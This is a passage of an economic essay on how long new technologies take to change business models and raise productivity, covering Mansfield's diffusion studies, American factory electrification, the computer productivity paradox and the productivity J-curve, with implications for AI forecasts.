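# How long new technology takes to change business models in drug development and industry, and what that implies for AI forecasts

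## What "five to ten years" measures, and how new technology spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first user to most of the people or firms that could use it. Economists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mainly because an invention does little for living standards while only a handful of firms have it. Managers and investors care about it because they must decide when to buy. Many of them use the rule of thumb that a new technology takes five to ten years to change how companies make money, and longer in regulated industries such as medicines. People now also use this rule when they argue about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will affect profits and growth.

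Nobody can test the rule because it doesn't say when the five to ten years start or end. "How companies make money" is also vague. "Business model" is a more useful term, meaning what a company sells, to whom, how it produces it and how it earns its margin. A firm that buys a new tool to do the same work has adopted the tool without changing its business model.

### Five clocks

Economists call the time between two points in a technology's spread an adoption lag. The number means little unless both points are stated, because "the time a technology takes" can refer to at least five lags.

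| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to market | First working demonstration | First commercial use |
| Spread among firms | First commercial use in an industry | Half of the industry's firms use it (in some studies 90%, or all) |
| Spread within a firm | The firm begins to adopt | The firm does most of the relevant work with it |
| Adoption to a new business model | The firm's first use | The firm changes what it sells, to whom, how it produces or how it earns its margin |
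| Adoption to productivity | First use, in a firm or an economy | A measurable rise in output per hour, or in output that extra labour and capital do not explain |

An invention can take more than ten years to reach the market, and only then can a second firm decide whether to adopt it. In nuclear power, an example from Grübler's *Time for a Change*, the gap was sixteen years. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor showed in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to sell electricity in 1958. Grübler puts the typical gap at fifteen to forty years, based on several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries. That range covers only inventions that reached a market, and most never do.

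Drug companies' roughly six-year adoption cycle, covered in the section on clinical trials, measures how long a technology takes to spread within a firm. The productivity J-curve describes the period from adoption to higher productivity. Measured productivity dips while firms pay for redesign and training, then rises when that spending produces returns.

These periods also overlap, so adding them together overstates the total time. A start-up can build a new business model around a technology from the day it is founded, while most companies in its industry have yet to buy the technology.

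### General-purpose technologies and the S-curve

Some technologies, such as a better bottle-filling machine, serve a single industry. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Industries find uses for it at different times, so it has no single date of adoption. Grübler sorts technical change into four levels, from small improvements to whole families of technologies that arrive together with new organisations and institutions, and he expects the higher levels to take longer. This is reason enough to be wary of applying a figure for single machines to electricity or AI.

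For one technology in one group of users, the usual picture is an S-shaped curve: slow growth, then fast, then slow again. Grübler finds it in the founding of Cistercian monasteries in medieval Europe and in the building of American canals. The simplest explanation is imitation. At first there are few users to copy. In the middle there are plenty of users and plenty of firms still to persuade, and by the end hardly anyone is left. If growth in each period is proportional both to the share of firms that have the technology and to the share that do not, the result is the logistic curve:

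share = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here t is time in years, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets how fast the share rises. Rearranging the formula gives k(t − m) = ln(share/(1 − share)). The logarithm is −2.197 at 10% and 2.197 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% of firms takes 4.39/k years. If k is 0.5, that is 8.8 years.

If the midpoint is at year ten, the share of firms using the technology in year zero is 0.7%, or one firm in an industry of 150. By year five it is only 7.6%, and a sceptic could fairly call the technology a disappointment. The share then reaches 50% in year ten and 92% in year fifteen. The same curve therefore gives 8.8 years if we measure from 10% to 90% of firms, or ten years if we measure from the first firm to half of them.

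Real values of k vary widely. Grübler uses the same 10%-to-90% measure and gets 31 years for the American canal network (a k of about 0.14), 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads. Cars took twelve years to replace horses on American roads (a k of about 0.37), and catalytic converters also took twelve to spread through the car fleet. He attributes the match to horses and cars having similar working lives, about ten to twelve years, since owners switched when the old one wore out. New processes in American steelmaking took anywhere from under two decades to nearly seven decades to spread.

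The logistic curve describes past diffusion well, but fitting one to the first few years of data and reading off the date of saturation is mostly guesswork. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, points out that k need not stay constant. Suppliers may be unable to keep up with orders, the price may fall, and the old technology often improves under pressure from the new one. Users also learn, and Hall (2003) notes that what they learn feeds back into improvements of the original invention. The ceiling can move too. After cars replaced horses, they made commuter suburbs possible, which created demand for more cars. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also find that the logistic pattern breaks down when one measures how intensively people use a technology as well as whether they have it.

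### How fast firms copy one another

The best-known evidence for something like "five to ten years" comes from economist Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), which traced how quickly firms in bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads took up twelve important innovations. These were mostly heavy equipment, such as the continuous mining machine in coal and the continuous wide strip mill in steel. According to Metcalfe's summary, five to ten years passed on average before half the firms in an industry began using an innovation, and in many cases it took longer.

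The spread around that average is wide. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2014) reports Mansfield's finding that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines. Looking back in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield wrote that it generally took more than ten years from first commercial use for all the major firms in the four industries to start using a new technique. "Five to ten years" and "more than ten years" are therefore both fair reports of the same research, because the first refers to adoption by half the firms and the second to adoption by all of them.

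Mansfield built a model of imitation to explain the differences. He assumed that the fraction of remaining firms that adopt a technique in a given year rises with the share of firms already using it and with its profitability, and falls with the size of the outlay. By approximating the unknown relation and dropping the higher-order terms, he derived a logistic curve with a fixed k for each innovation. He then fitted a curve to each of the twelve histories and checked whether profitability and outlay predicted k. Metcalfe reports that they typically accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in k.

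*Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) restates the model in years. It measures profitability as the payback period firms normally required of an investment divided by the innovation's own payback period. For an innovation that costs 0.5% of a firm's assets and pays for itself in two-thirds of the required time, the fitted equation gives about 22 years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of major railroads, compared with about 16 years in steel and about nine in brewing. If the innovation pays for itself in half the required time, the railroad figure falls by more than half, to under ten years.

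I think that sensitivity is more useful than the average. It suggests that the pace of adoption depends heavily on how good the investment is, and that a single-number rule will fail for both very good and very mediocre technologies.

The fit is less impressive, however, given that the equation has six fitted numbers (a constant for each industry and two slopes) and is based on only twelve innovations. Mansfield cautioned that the differences between railroads, coal and steel could be due to chance, although the gap between railroads and brewing was too large for that. His sample covers major firms and important innovations, so it leaves out innovations that failed. A forecaster in year two also does not know the payback period, which is the model's most important input.

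The model is also of little use for identifying early adopters. Large firms and firms with more to gain tended to adopt sooner, but Mansfield found only a weak tendency for the same firms to be early with every innovation. A firm's growth, profits and liquidity had no consistent relation to how quickly it adopted.

### From the first purchase to regular use

In his 1961 study, Mansfield counted a firm as having adopted a technique once it began to use it, even on one machine in one plant. He separately studied how long firms then took to switch over, using diesel locomotives as the example. For thirty randomly chosen American railroads, he measured how long it took for diesels to go from 10% of the company's locomotives to 90%. The average was nine years, but six companies took only three or four, and three took fourteen or more. This came on top of the roughly fifteen years it took for all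 the major railroads to start using diesels, although firms that started late tended to convert faster.

Metcalfe stresses that a technology's effect on the economy is the product of the two processes. If half the firms in an industry of equal-sized firms use a technology for half of their output, it accounts for a quarter of the industry's output, though a survey that counts users would show 50% adoption.

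Outsiders usually can't tell why firms fail to adopt a profitable technology, because its costs and benefits are unclear. Atkin and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a technology themselves. Working with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, they designed a die that cuts more pentagonal panels from each sheet of artificial leather. By a conservative estimate, it lowered total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%, and it required almost no other change to production. They gave it to 35 firms in May 2012. Fifteen months later, five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

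The obstacle was how workers were paid. Over 90% of the firms paid cutters purely by the piece, and the new die slowed them down at first, so cutters would lose earnings while the owner benefited. Some workers told owners that the die was no good. In a random half of these firms, the researchers then offered one cutter and one printer per firm a bonus of about a month's wages for showing that they could use the die. Of the thirteen firms in that half that had not yet adopted the die, five then did. In the other half, where owners got only a reminder and the offer of a demonstration, none of thirteen did.

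These are tiny samples from one trade in one city, so I would not infer a general adoption rate from them. But the experiment isolates a cause for which historical data provide only suggestive evidence. The die was free and it worked, but firms also needed to make a small change in how they paid people. Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on such changes, including redesign, training, data and new procedures. It came to less than $300 a firm for the football die, but a general-purpose technology can require rebuilding the plant.

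### Why the figure for countries is nearly half a century

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found a much longer lag. They estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries, and countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. The technologies came from transport, telecommunications, information technology, health care, steel and electricity. An earlier version of the paper put the average at 47 years, the figure that McCune (2008) reported to the payments industry in *Technology Adoption*.

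Comin and Hobijn's forty-five years and Mansfield's five to ten years measure different things. Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and their average includes the poorest countries in the world. Mansfield counts from the first commercial product until half the major firms in an industry have the technology, and his figure covers large companies in the richest countries. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, treats spread among producers within a country and spread across borders as two kinds of evidence, with a separate theoretical framework for each.

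Grübler dates the first English railways to the 1820s and finds that they covered most of Western and Central Europe by the 1850s, but they reached the Albanian region almost a century after England. An average over countries gives Albania the same weight as England, so the 45-year figure is a poor guide for forecasts about large firms in rich countries. It does not prove that AI or any other technology must take half a century.

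Researchers disagree about whether technologies spread faster in countries that adopt them late. In later work on the same data, which Stokey (2018) summarises in lecture slides, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri find that each technology spreads at its own speed, which is much the same everywhere, and that countries differ mainly in when the spread starts. In the logistic formula, k depends on the technology and m on the country. But in Grübler's figures, car ownership levelled off sooner after cars were introduced in countries that adopted them late than it had in the United States, though at fewer cars per person. Mansfield also thought that late countries caught up faster.

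### Whether the lags have shortened

Comin and Hobijn find that countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that gaps between countries in how much they use a technology have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Multinational companies are part of the reason. Mansfield reports that technologies less than five years old made up about 27% of those that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries in 1960–68, and about 75% in 1969–78.

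The evidence is thinner for firms within one country. Mansfield tested for a time trend in his original sample and found one towards faster adoption, but it was not statistically significant. In his later review he said only that diffusion may have sped up. Most of the 265 American diffusion processes in Grübler's earlier collection, which Atkin and colleagues cite, took 15 to 30 years. This counts against the idea that a decade is normal, but the collection mixes canals with consumer goods and cannot show whether firms now adopt technology faster than they used to.

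The most detailed recent measurement also found that new technologies spread slowly. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) searched patents for phrases that mark new technologies, then looked for the same phrases in job advertisements and companies' earnings calls to see where firms were hiring people to work with each technology. Of the technologies with the largest economic impact, 56% came from two places, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor of the United States. Hiring then spread outwards, taking around 50 years to disperse fully. The early jobs went to highly skilled people, and the average skill level fell as the technology matured. The most skilled jobs stayed near the technology's birthplace for decades.

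The fifty-year figure measures how long jobs take to spread across the United States, and a technology can reach customers everywhere while the people who build it stay in California. The figure must also rest partly on projection, since INET's *How Do Tech Innovations Really Spread*, an account of an earlier version of the research, describes tracking innovations that affected businesses over the past two decades. I think it is good evidence that expertise spreads slowly, but weak evidence of how soon a typical firm buys a tool.

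The lag before a technology reaches a new country has clearly shrunk, and delivering software over the internet may have cut it to almost nothing for many products. But a firm that can get a technology on the day of its release still has to retrain its staff, change how it pays them and perhaps find something new to sell. None of these measurements shows that firms have become faster at making these changes.

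## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1920s

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of a technology that spread for decades before it raised productivity. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), an electric motor first drove factory machinery in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Motors made up just over half of factories' capacity for driving machinery by 1919, about 36 years later, and output per hour rose fast only in the following decade. Economists still disagree about whether individual factories had to wait a long time after electrifying to see gains, or whether most factories electrified late.

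### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were working, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room.

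The first factories to electrify kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one basement motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill could use water power from a distance, but nothing changed on the factory floor. According to *Westinghouse Engineer* (1950), the main question in this period was whether the motor was big enough.

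Devine uses "group drive" to mean several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines, though popular accounts often use the name for the arrangement just described. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example of group drive in Devine's sense. By 1892 it had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, and each shop could stop its own machines, or work overtime without turning the shafts in other shops. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's group-drive proposal although it was the most expensive bid. The mill's seventeen motors hung from the ceiling, so they took up no floor space, and they did not spark, which mattered because the air was full of lint.

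Unit drive puts a motor on each machine and does away with the shafts. Some engineers already wanted this in 1895, but most advised against it for all but the largest machines because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines share a motor. A shared motor has to meet only the average load of its group, plus a margin, while a machine's own motor must meet that machine's peak load. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it hard to say which system was better without knowing all the conditions in a plant, though he thought unit drive was by then more common in new installations.

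### Why layout mattered more than cheaper power

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel or purchased electricity was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving on a 3% share would have lowered total costs by less than 1%. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

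He and others valued the freedom to rearrange the work. Machines no longer had to line up with shafts, so managers could place them in the order a product needed them, which reduced carrying back and forth. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been, and workers could take portable tools to a large workpiece instead of moving it. Machines held a steadier speed. A breakdown stopped only one machine, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. Economic historians David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that buildings no longer had to carry heavy overhead gear, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey factories where materials moved in a line from one end to the other.

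In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30%, and sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Owners who were pleased with their motors had more reason to report results, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even a fraction of the reported gain would be worth far more than anything a factory could save on coal.

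A mill that replaced its engine with one large motor kept its business model, while a firm that rebuilt its plant around unit drive changed how it made its goods. The distinction was not always clear. Henry Ford's Highland Park plant, where the assembly line matured just before the First World War, used both group and unit drive.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for all American manufacturing put the spread of motors beside what factories got from their workers and equipment.

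| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Factories made 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. In manufacturing, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital, rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–19 to 5.3% a year in 1919–29, according to David and Wright. It rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a cause that most of manufacturing shared.

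Electricity's share of capacity rose by 28 percentage points in the decade before 1919 and by 25 points in the decade after. If motors alone had raised productivity, the gains should have been similar in both decades. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the 50% mark. This explains little of the difference between the two decades, because with the shares in the table, a technology that cut its users' costs by a fifth would have raised productivity by about 6% in each. Something else must have changed around 1919. The move to unit drive fits the timing, since Devine concludes that it became the main form of electric drive only after the war.

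Paul David had tested this link in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the paper that made the case famous by comparing it with business computing. Across industries, he compared the change in total factor productivity growth between 1909–19 and 1919–29, adjusted for energy use, with capacity in "secondary" electric motors. Productivity growth accelerated more in industries that installed more of these motors. Statistically, the motors accounted for about half of the five-point acceleration in manufacturing as a whole, leaving the rest to other changes such as continuous processes and shift work.

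The test depends on how well secondary motors measure unit drive. David uses them as a proxy because, as he describes them, they drove the tools on the factory floor. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, instead define motors by their power source. Secondary motors run on electricity that the factory generates itself, and primary motors run on electricity from a utility. By that definition, a small motor on a lathe is primary if the factory buys its power, and a huge motor turning a line shaft is secondary if the factory has its own generator. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which drive systems factories used, so the proxy is hard to check.

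The effect of motors is also hard to separate from other causes. Industries with booming demand built new plants, which had better layouts, newer machines and fuller use of capacity as well as motors. Crocker's reports allow a rough check on the size of the effect. If every factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 25%, productivity would have grown by an extra 2.3% a year, a little under half of the acceleration. Not every factory switched, so David's estimate looks too high unless the redesigned plants of the 1920s gained much more than those of 1901.

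David and Wright give equal attention to the labour market. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 cut off the supply. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to general prices than ten years earlier. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. The industries with the largest gains in output per worker also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per worker rose. David and Wright think that rising wages and electrification reinforced each other, since a plant with a fast, continuous flow of materials had more use for reliable, experienced staff. That makes it difficult to say how much of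 the surge in productivity would have happened if one or the other had been absent.

### What held factories back

David attributes most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner gains from scrapping a plant only when its running costs exceed the full cost of a new one, including the building. A steam-powered mill that was already paid for could stay below that level for decades. New designs therefore appeared first in industries that were expanding anyway, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Elsewhere, many firms added group-drive motors and kept the old shafts and engines in place, which raised their capital per unit of output. This may partly explain why output per unit of capital fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919, though it had been falling since at least 1879, before factories had electric motors.

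Japan is a useful comparison because many of its small factories had not yet mechanised and so had no steam engines to replace. By 1930 it had moved its factories further towards electric power than the United States had, according to figures that David and Wright take from the economist Ryoshin Minami. Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing also rose in the 1920s, from 2.2% to 4.3% a year, but less abruptly than in America. David and Wright suspect that the American rise was sharper because the First World War had delayed investment in new plants, leaving more of it to be done in the 1920s.

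Electricity was also expensive at first. Its price relative to other goods fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Steam turbines made large power stations cheaper to run, alternating current carried the power further, and utilities merged into regional networks under state regulators instead of town councils. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Being able to buy electricity mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a power plant and had rented space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a rotating shaft.

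Even a firm with cheap electricity and a new building could not easily buy suitable machines. Toolmakers had designed their products for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but changing their speed spoiled their performance. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which each needed only a narrow range of speeds.

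Finally, few people knew how to design an electric factory. Engineers understood the principle by about 1900, but they still had to work out the details for each kind of plant in many different places. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's 1990 description of this process as the slow building up of "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". The builders were mostly small firms whose staff moved between companies, so a firm that paid to learn soon lost its advantage to rivals. Some utilities had a stronger reason to pay, because they would sell the power. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and provide the engineering and installation free.

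### How soon an electrified factory gained

These obstacles explain why factories were slow to electrify, but they do not show that a factory had to wait decades to benefit after electrifying. National totals cannot show this either, because total gains could grow just as slowly if each factory benefited soon after electrifying but factories electrified gradually.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, isolated electricity's effect on productivity using figures for each industry in each American county from 1890 to 1940. If electricity raises productivity, industries that used a lot of energy before electrification should pull further ahead of other industries in counties that happened to be near an early hydroelectric plant than in counties far from one. They did, and the gains in output per hour were rapid and long-lasting. Firms also quickly invested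 more per worker and reorganised production. Where firms were already large, productivity rose without much growth in employment, but where they were small, both output and employment grew.

Fiszbein and colleagues attribute more of the gain to cheaper energy than Devine's cost figures would suggest. But their method gives the most weight to places and industries where cheap power mattered most, so their estimate may be less informative about a typical factory. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, finds a compatible result in records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

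Most of the forty years therefore passed while motors were spreading among firms. The time from adoption to higher productivity seems to have been much shorter, at least for factories with access to cheap power. The popular version of the story, in which firms had motors for forty years before learning to use them, confuses these two periods.

### Whether other countries followed the same path

David warned in 2000 against using this history to predict how long later technologies will take, because the outcome depends on business and policy decisions not yet made. Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that electricity had a general effect on productivity even in its own time. They measured electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and tested statistically for a lasting rise in productivity as electricity spread. The relationship was strong in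 the United States but did not hold reliably in the other countries. Across 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

David and Wright interpret the British record differently from Ristuccia and Solomou. They point out that total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, and that by the end of the 1930s electricity had spread about as widely through British industry as through American industry. Ristuccia and Solomou reply that British factories still used far less electricity per worker than American factories, partly because they paid about 50% more for it in 1935.

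Their own figures allow another explanation for the weak results abroad, which is that the other countries electrified later. By the mid-1930s, factories in the four other countries used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1920, when the American surge was just beginning. A similar surge would therefore have come in the late 1930s and 1940s, when rearmament and war make productivity figures very hard to interpret. The British comparison also covers only five years, during a depression, which gave firms little time to rebuild their plants. The evidence from abroad is too weak to show that electricity failed to raise productivity there, but it also doesn't support a rule that a surge follows about forty years after a technology's first use.

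## Computers in American business, 1970s to 2000s

In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Personal computers were becoming popular, but output per worker had stagnated for more than a decade (Cassidy, *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History*, 2025). Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

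American labour productivity growth picked up about eight years later. It had been 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, according to Wladawsky-Berger's blog post on the paradox. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, puts it at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5% again in the 2010s. Over nine years, growth of 3% a year raises output per hour by 30%, compared with 14% at 1.5%.

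The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Firms could buy personal computers from about 1981, about fifteen years before productivity accelerated. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* counts 25 years of slow growth, which puts the start at around 1970. Both counts end when productivity accelerated nationally, but the history of electric motors shows that individual firms can gain long before that.

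### How computers changed retailing

Computerised stock control, of which Walmart became the best-known user, changed the business model of retailers and their suppliers. *Beyond Computation*, a review by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt from about 2000, describes the earlier system. Makers of soap and detergent offered shops discounts, rebates or cash to stock their products. Because these goods keep for a long time, retailers bought huge amounts during promotions, and factories faced swings in orders that had little to do with what shoppers were buying. Manufacturers changed their packaging more often to discourage hoarding, and set up audit departments to check retailers' purchases.

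Procter & Gamble pioneered a different arrangement, in which each retailer's checkout scanners sent sales data directly to the manufacturer. Computers handled orders, invoices and payments, and daily deliveries restocked the shelves. Steady low prices replaced promotions. Some retailers let one manufacturer set stock levels for a whole category, including its rivals' products. The arrangement changed who decided what a shop stocked and how retailers and manufacturers earned their margins.

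The medical supplier Baxter went through a similar change in stages. Its sales staff were writing out orders by hand, at $25 to $35 each, and a large hospital could place 50,000 a year, so Baxter first let hospitals order electronically. Once it had data on hospitals' stock, it began to design their stockrooms and replenish them automatically, so it was selling a service as well as supplies. The system cost $30 million to set up and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10–15 million a year. On those figures, it paid for itself in two and a half to just over four years, not counting any extra sales.

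Researchers tend to write up successes, and many large computer projects failed, so Baxter's payback period is probably shorter than average. It still shows that a firm could profit from a new business model well within a decade.

### Makers and users of computers

The computer industry was improving so quickly that it could have raised national productivity even if its customers had gained nothing. In 1997 Americans spent about 1.4% of GDP on computer hardware, and its price, adjusted for quality, was falling by about 25% a year. The same spending therefore bought additional hardware worth about 0.35% of GDP each year. Annual productivity growth rose by at least one percentage point after 1995, so better hardware can account for at most about a third of the increase. The actual share must be smaller, because prices were already falling before 1995.

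The makers' share of the revival is larger under a broader definition. Economist Robert Gordon calculated that computer hardware was lowering American inflation by almost half a point a year, and that including telecommunications equipment would bring the figure close to a full point. The users' share of the revival could therefore be anywhere from most of it to rather little.

The productivity split between computer makers and users depends on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so better data would not fully settle it. If statisticians decide that prices fell faster, the makers get credit for more output, but the users appear to have bought more equipment and so look less productive. The economy's total productivity stays the same. For example, an insurer with a constant computer budget counts as using twice as much computing when prices halve, so it must produce more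 just to keep its measured total factor productivity level.

In *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) attribute America's lead in productivity growth to both its research and development and its economic dynamism, which helps innovative firms enter markets and new technologies and business models spread.

### Returns after one year and after seven

Data on individual firms avoid some of these problems, and they showed gains by the early 1990s. In studies of more than 300 large American firms between 1988 and 1992, each dollar of computer capital was generally associated with more than 60 cents of extra output a year. Owning that capital cost about 42 cents a year, mostly because computers lose value quickly. At least among large firms, then, computers were paying for themselves several years before the national revival.

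In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) compared changes in computer capital with changes in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the productivity gains associated with computers were about what a normal return on the computers would produce, but over five to seven years they were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that computers came with large, slow complementary investments, such as new ways of organising work, that company accounts left out.

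The exact multiple is uncertain. An early draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used data from 600 firms and found returns two to five times greater over seven years than over one, while Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review gave a range of two to eight. Random errors in the data could also produce part of the pattern. Errors in a firm's reported computer stock are about as large over one year as over seven, but the real change is usually much bigger over seven years, so errors reduce the measured effect more in short comparisons.

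Firms that are already successful may also buy more computers. One study of factories found that those with the most advanced equipment had often been more productive before they installed it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this by statistically isolating changes in computer spending that a firm's own success had not caused, and their estimates of computers' effect usually went up. They acknowledged that good methods for this were scarce and that cause and effect probably ran both ways.

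The study's one-year gains already covered the cost of the computers, so its five-to-seven-year figure doesn't show that firms waited that long for a benefit, and it supports the five-to-ten-year rule less than it seems to. The study also can't show when the gains stopped growing, because eight years of data allow no comparison longer than seven years.

### Firms that reorganised gained more

A medical-products manufacturer that researchers called MacroMed shows why the larger gains could take years. It bought computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of products. It also let workers schedule the machines and abolished piece rates, the pay system that had discouraged football makers in Sialkot from using their new die. The results were still disappointing. The new machines were flexible enough that workers could run them almost exactly like the old ones. Workers kept habits that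 had made sense on the old equipment, such as avoiding stops to switch products, and half-finished goods piled up.

Managers eventually put the equipment in a new plant with hand-picked young employees who knew little of the old methods. Productivity rose so much that the company painted the windows black to keep competitors from looking in. A rival could have bought similar machines but would still have had to work out how to use them.

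Surveys suggest that MacroMed was not unusual. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed about 400 large firms on how they organised work, and found that heavier users of information technology (IT) gave more authority to individuals and teams and employed more skilled people. At firms more decentralised than the median, a given percentage increase in IT went with a 13% larger rise in output than at the median firm. Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were 5% more productive on average than firms in the top half for only one.

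These results make it less likely that the long-run gains were only a statistical artefact, because there is no obvious reason why noise in the computer data would make decentralised firms look better. But they are correlations, and good managers may have bought computers, delegated more and run better companies for other reasons. A 5% advantage is also modest compared with what happened at MacroMed, though it is an average across hundreds of firms, many of which had only partly reorganised.

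### The productivity J-curve

If reorganisation is an investment, official statistics record it badly. Syverson gives the example of employees who redesign a company. Statisticians would count an office block built by the same employees as output, but they count the redesign only as a cost, even though both would help the firm produce more for years.

Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock modelled the consequences, which they called the productivity J-curve. While firms are making these unmeasured investments, output looks too low for the labour and capital used, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the redesigned organisation helps to produce goods, but the statistics don't count it as capital. The extra output has no matching measured input, so measured productivity growth is too high.

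Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For three years it assigns ten of them to build a new ordering system instead, so it gives up 30 units of goods. The finished system never wears out and raises output by 6 units a year, a 20% return.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers building the system | Official output | Output including work on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
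| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | 106 | 106 |

Official output per worker falls by 10% in year one and jumps by almost 18% in year four, when everyone returns to making goods and the system starts to raise output. If the statistics counted the system as an investment, output per worker would stay level for three years and then rise by 6%. Total factor productivity would not change, because the extra 6 units are the return on the new capital. By the end of year eight, the firm has recovered the 30 units it gave up. The technology could therefore be said to take four years to raise productivity or eight years to recover the firm's investment.

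The error in measured growth disappears if spending on such projects is steady, because each year's new investment then roughly offsets the wear on earlier investments. Spending on research and development has largely become steady, according to Wladawsky-Berger's account of the model, but spending on software was still growing faster than other investment.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses share prices to estimate how much unmeasured investments affect productivity figures. If investors value a firm at far more than its measured assets, and the gap grows with the firm's computers and software, some of that gap may be the value of unmeasured investments. On this basis, the paper estimates that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, counting only intangible investments related to computer hardware and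 software.

The 15.9% is a cumulative difference. If it had built up evenly since 1981, it would have added about 0.4 points to growth every year, which would explain none of the acceleration after 1995. The J-curve can explain that acceleration only if firms' unmeasured spending was growing especially fast beforehand. The method also assumes that share prices reflect productive assets, but they can reflect monopoly power or a bubble too. An earlier, similar calculation by Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang used data that ended in 1994, so the internet bubble cannot have caused its result.

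### Mismeasured services and too few computers

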